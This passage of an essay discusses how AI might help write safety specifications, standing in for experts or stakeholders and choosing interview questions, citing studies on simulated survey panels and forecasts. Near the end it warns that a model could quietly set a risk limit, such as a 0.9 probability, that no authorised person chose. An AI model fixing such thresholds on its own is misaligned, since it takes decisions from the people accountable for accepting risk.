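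Theorem makes the general case for this approach in *lf-lean*. People define a "specification generator" once for a type of task, and it produces a specification for each new case, so the amount of human oversight stays constant as the number of verified tasks grows. The company's example is translating programs from one proof language to another, where every translation must behave like the original. Such a general rule is harder to find for physical systems, because a requirement such as a dose limit depends on information about patients, which the translation rule doesn't need.

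### Can a model stand in for an expert?

If a model could answer as an expert would, an engineer wouldn't need to wait for the expert. *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues' report of a September 2025 research seminar, summarises a talk by Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, who had given people and AI agents the same task of specifying adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they settled details too early and let early errors spread and the meanings of terms drift. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions". People kept reformulating the problem and drew on background knowledge before they committed to anything formal.

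These findings are preliminary, and newer models may do better. The findings also concern designing a specification, which is broader than answering a question about drugs or aircraft. Models are trained on far more medical and engineering literature than any one expert has read, so they are probably a good source of published facts. They are less likely to have information about what nurses on a particular ward do when an alarm goes off at night, because it may not be written down anywhere.

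Models have done well on some numerical judgements. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. Those forecasts could be scored within months, when the answers became known. Checking an estimate that a sensor fails once in a million hours would take much longer. Analysts could test a model's calibration with seed questions, as Cooke's method does with human experts, but the answers would have to be unpublished. A model that had seen them in training would look much better calibrated than it was.

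### Can it stand in for a stakeholder?

The most encouraging result for simulated stakeholders comes from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. It matched their answers on a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Such a model could save stakeholders from answering many follow-up questions, but the researchers first had to collect about 2,100 hours of interviews.

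AI substitutes for people are less convincing when they aren't based on interviews. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions about political and social groups as people of various ages, backgrounds and political views. The average answers were close to those in a real national survey, but they varied less than real people's answers. They also changed with the wording of the prompt and over a few months.

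Too little variation in simulated answers is a serious problem when the question is how much harm to accept. If the limit is the median answer, a simulated panel with the right average might come close to the limit real people would set. But if a minority can veto a limit it finds intolerable, the outcome depends on the people whose views the simulation is most likely to miss. Neither study asked people how much risk they would accept from a particular system, so we don't know whether a simulation would get even the median right.

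A company that simulates the public also has a conflict of interest, because it could try several models and prompts until the simulated public accepted the limit it wanted. Even if a simulation correctly predicted that residents would accept a risk, the residents themselves would not have accepted it. They would have missed the chance a real panel gives them to ask for compensation, demand a different design or change their minds after hearing from others.

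### Fewer questions, but whose answers?

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's mind. He also argues that a system should get as many correct specifications as possible from each answer the user gives. TiCoder combines these ideas by leaving every decision to a person and using computation to choose which questions are worth asking.

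Most safety properties, though, involve more than one person's intent. The manufacturer, the nurse and the patient may each intend something different for the infusion pump. Users may also be wrong about facts about the surroundings, such as how far a lift car travels after its motor stops. For these facts, a measurement is better evidence than anyone's approval.

AI can help people choose a limit by calculating each option's downsides and whom it would affect. The greater danger is that it sets the limit itself without anyone noticing. In the dressing-robot project, "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. A model could as easily write 0.99, which would allow a tenth as many missed collisions, and both numbers would look equally precise in the finished formula. It would be safer for models to leave such numbers blank, as the University of Minnesota did with "x seconds",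 until somebody with the authority to choose them has done so.

The cost model gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Suppose AI cuts the 250 hours of formalisation to 25, and better questions halve the 320 hours of interviews. The first version would then take 265 hours instead of 650. If review took twice as long because reviewers had to look for mistakes that the AI copied from the code, the total would be 345 hours, 93 per cent of it for interviews and review. Both reductions are guesses, and the one for interviews has less evidence.

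Better questions save the most time when people agree on what they want but haven't expressed it precisely, and much less when they understand each other and still disagree. If residents want a limit of one death in a million years and a company wants one in ten thousand, a well-chosen question can reveal the difference within minutes, but the two sides still have to negotiate.
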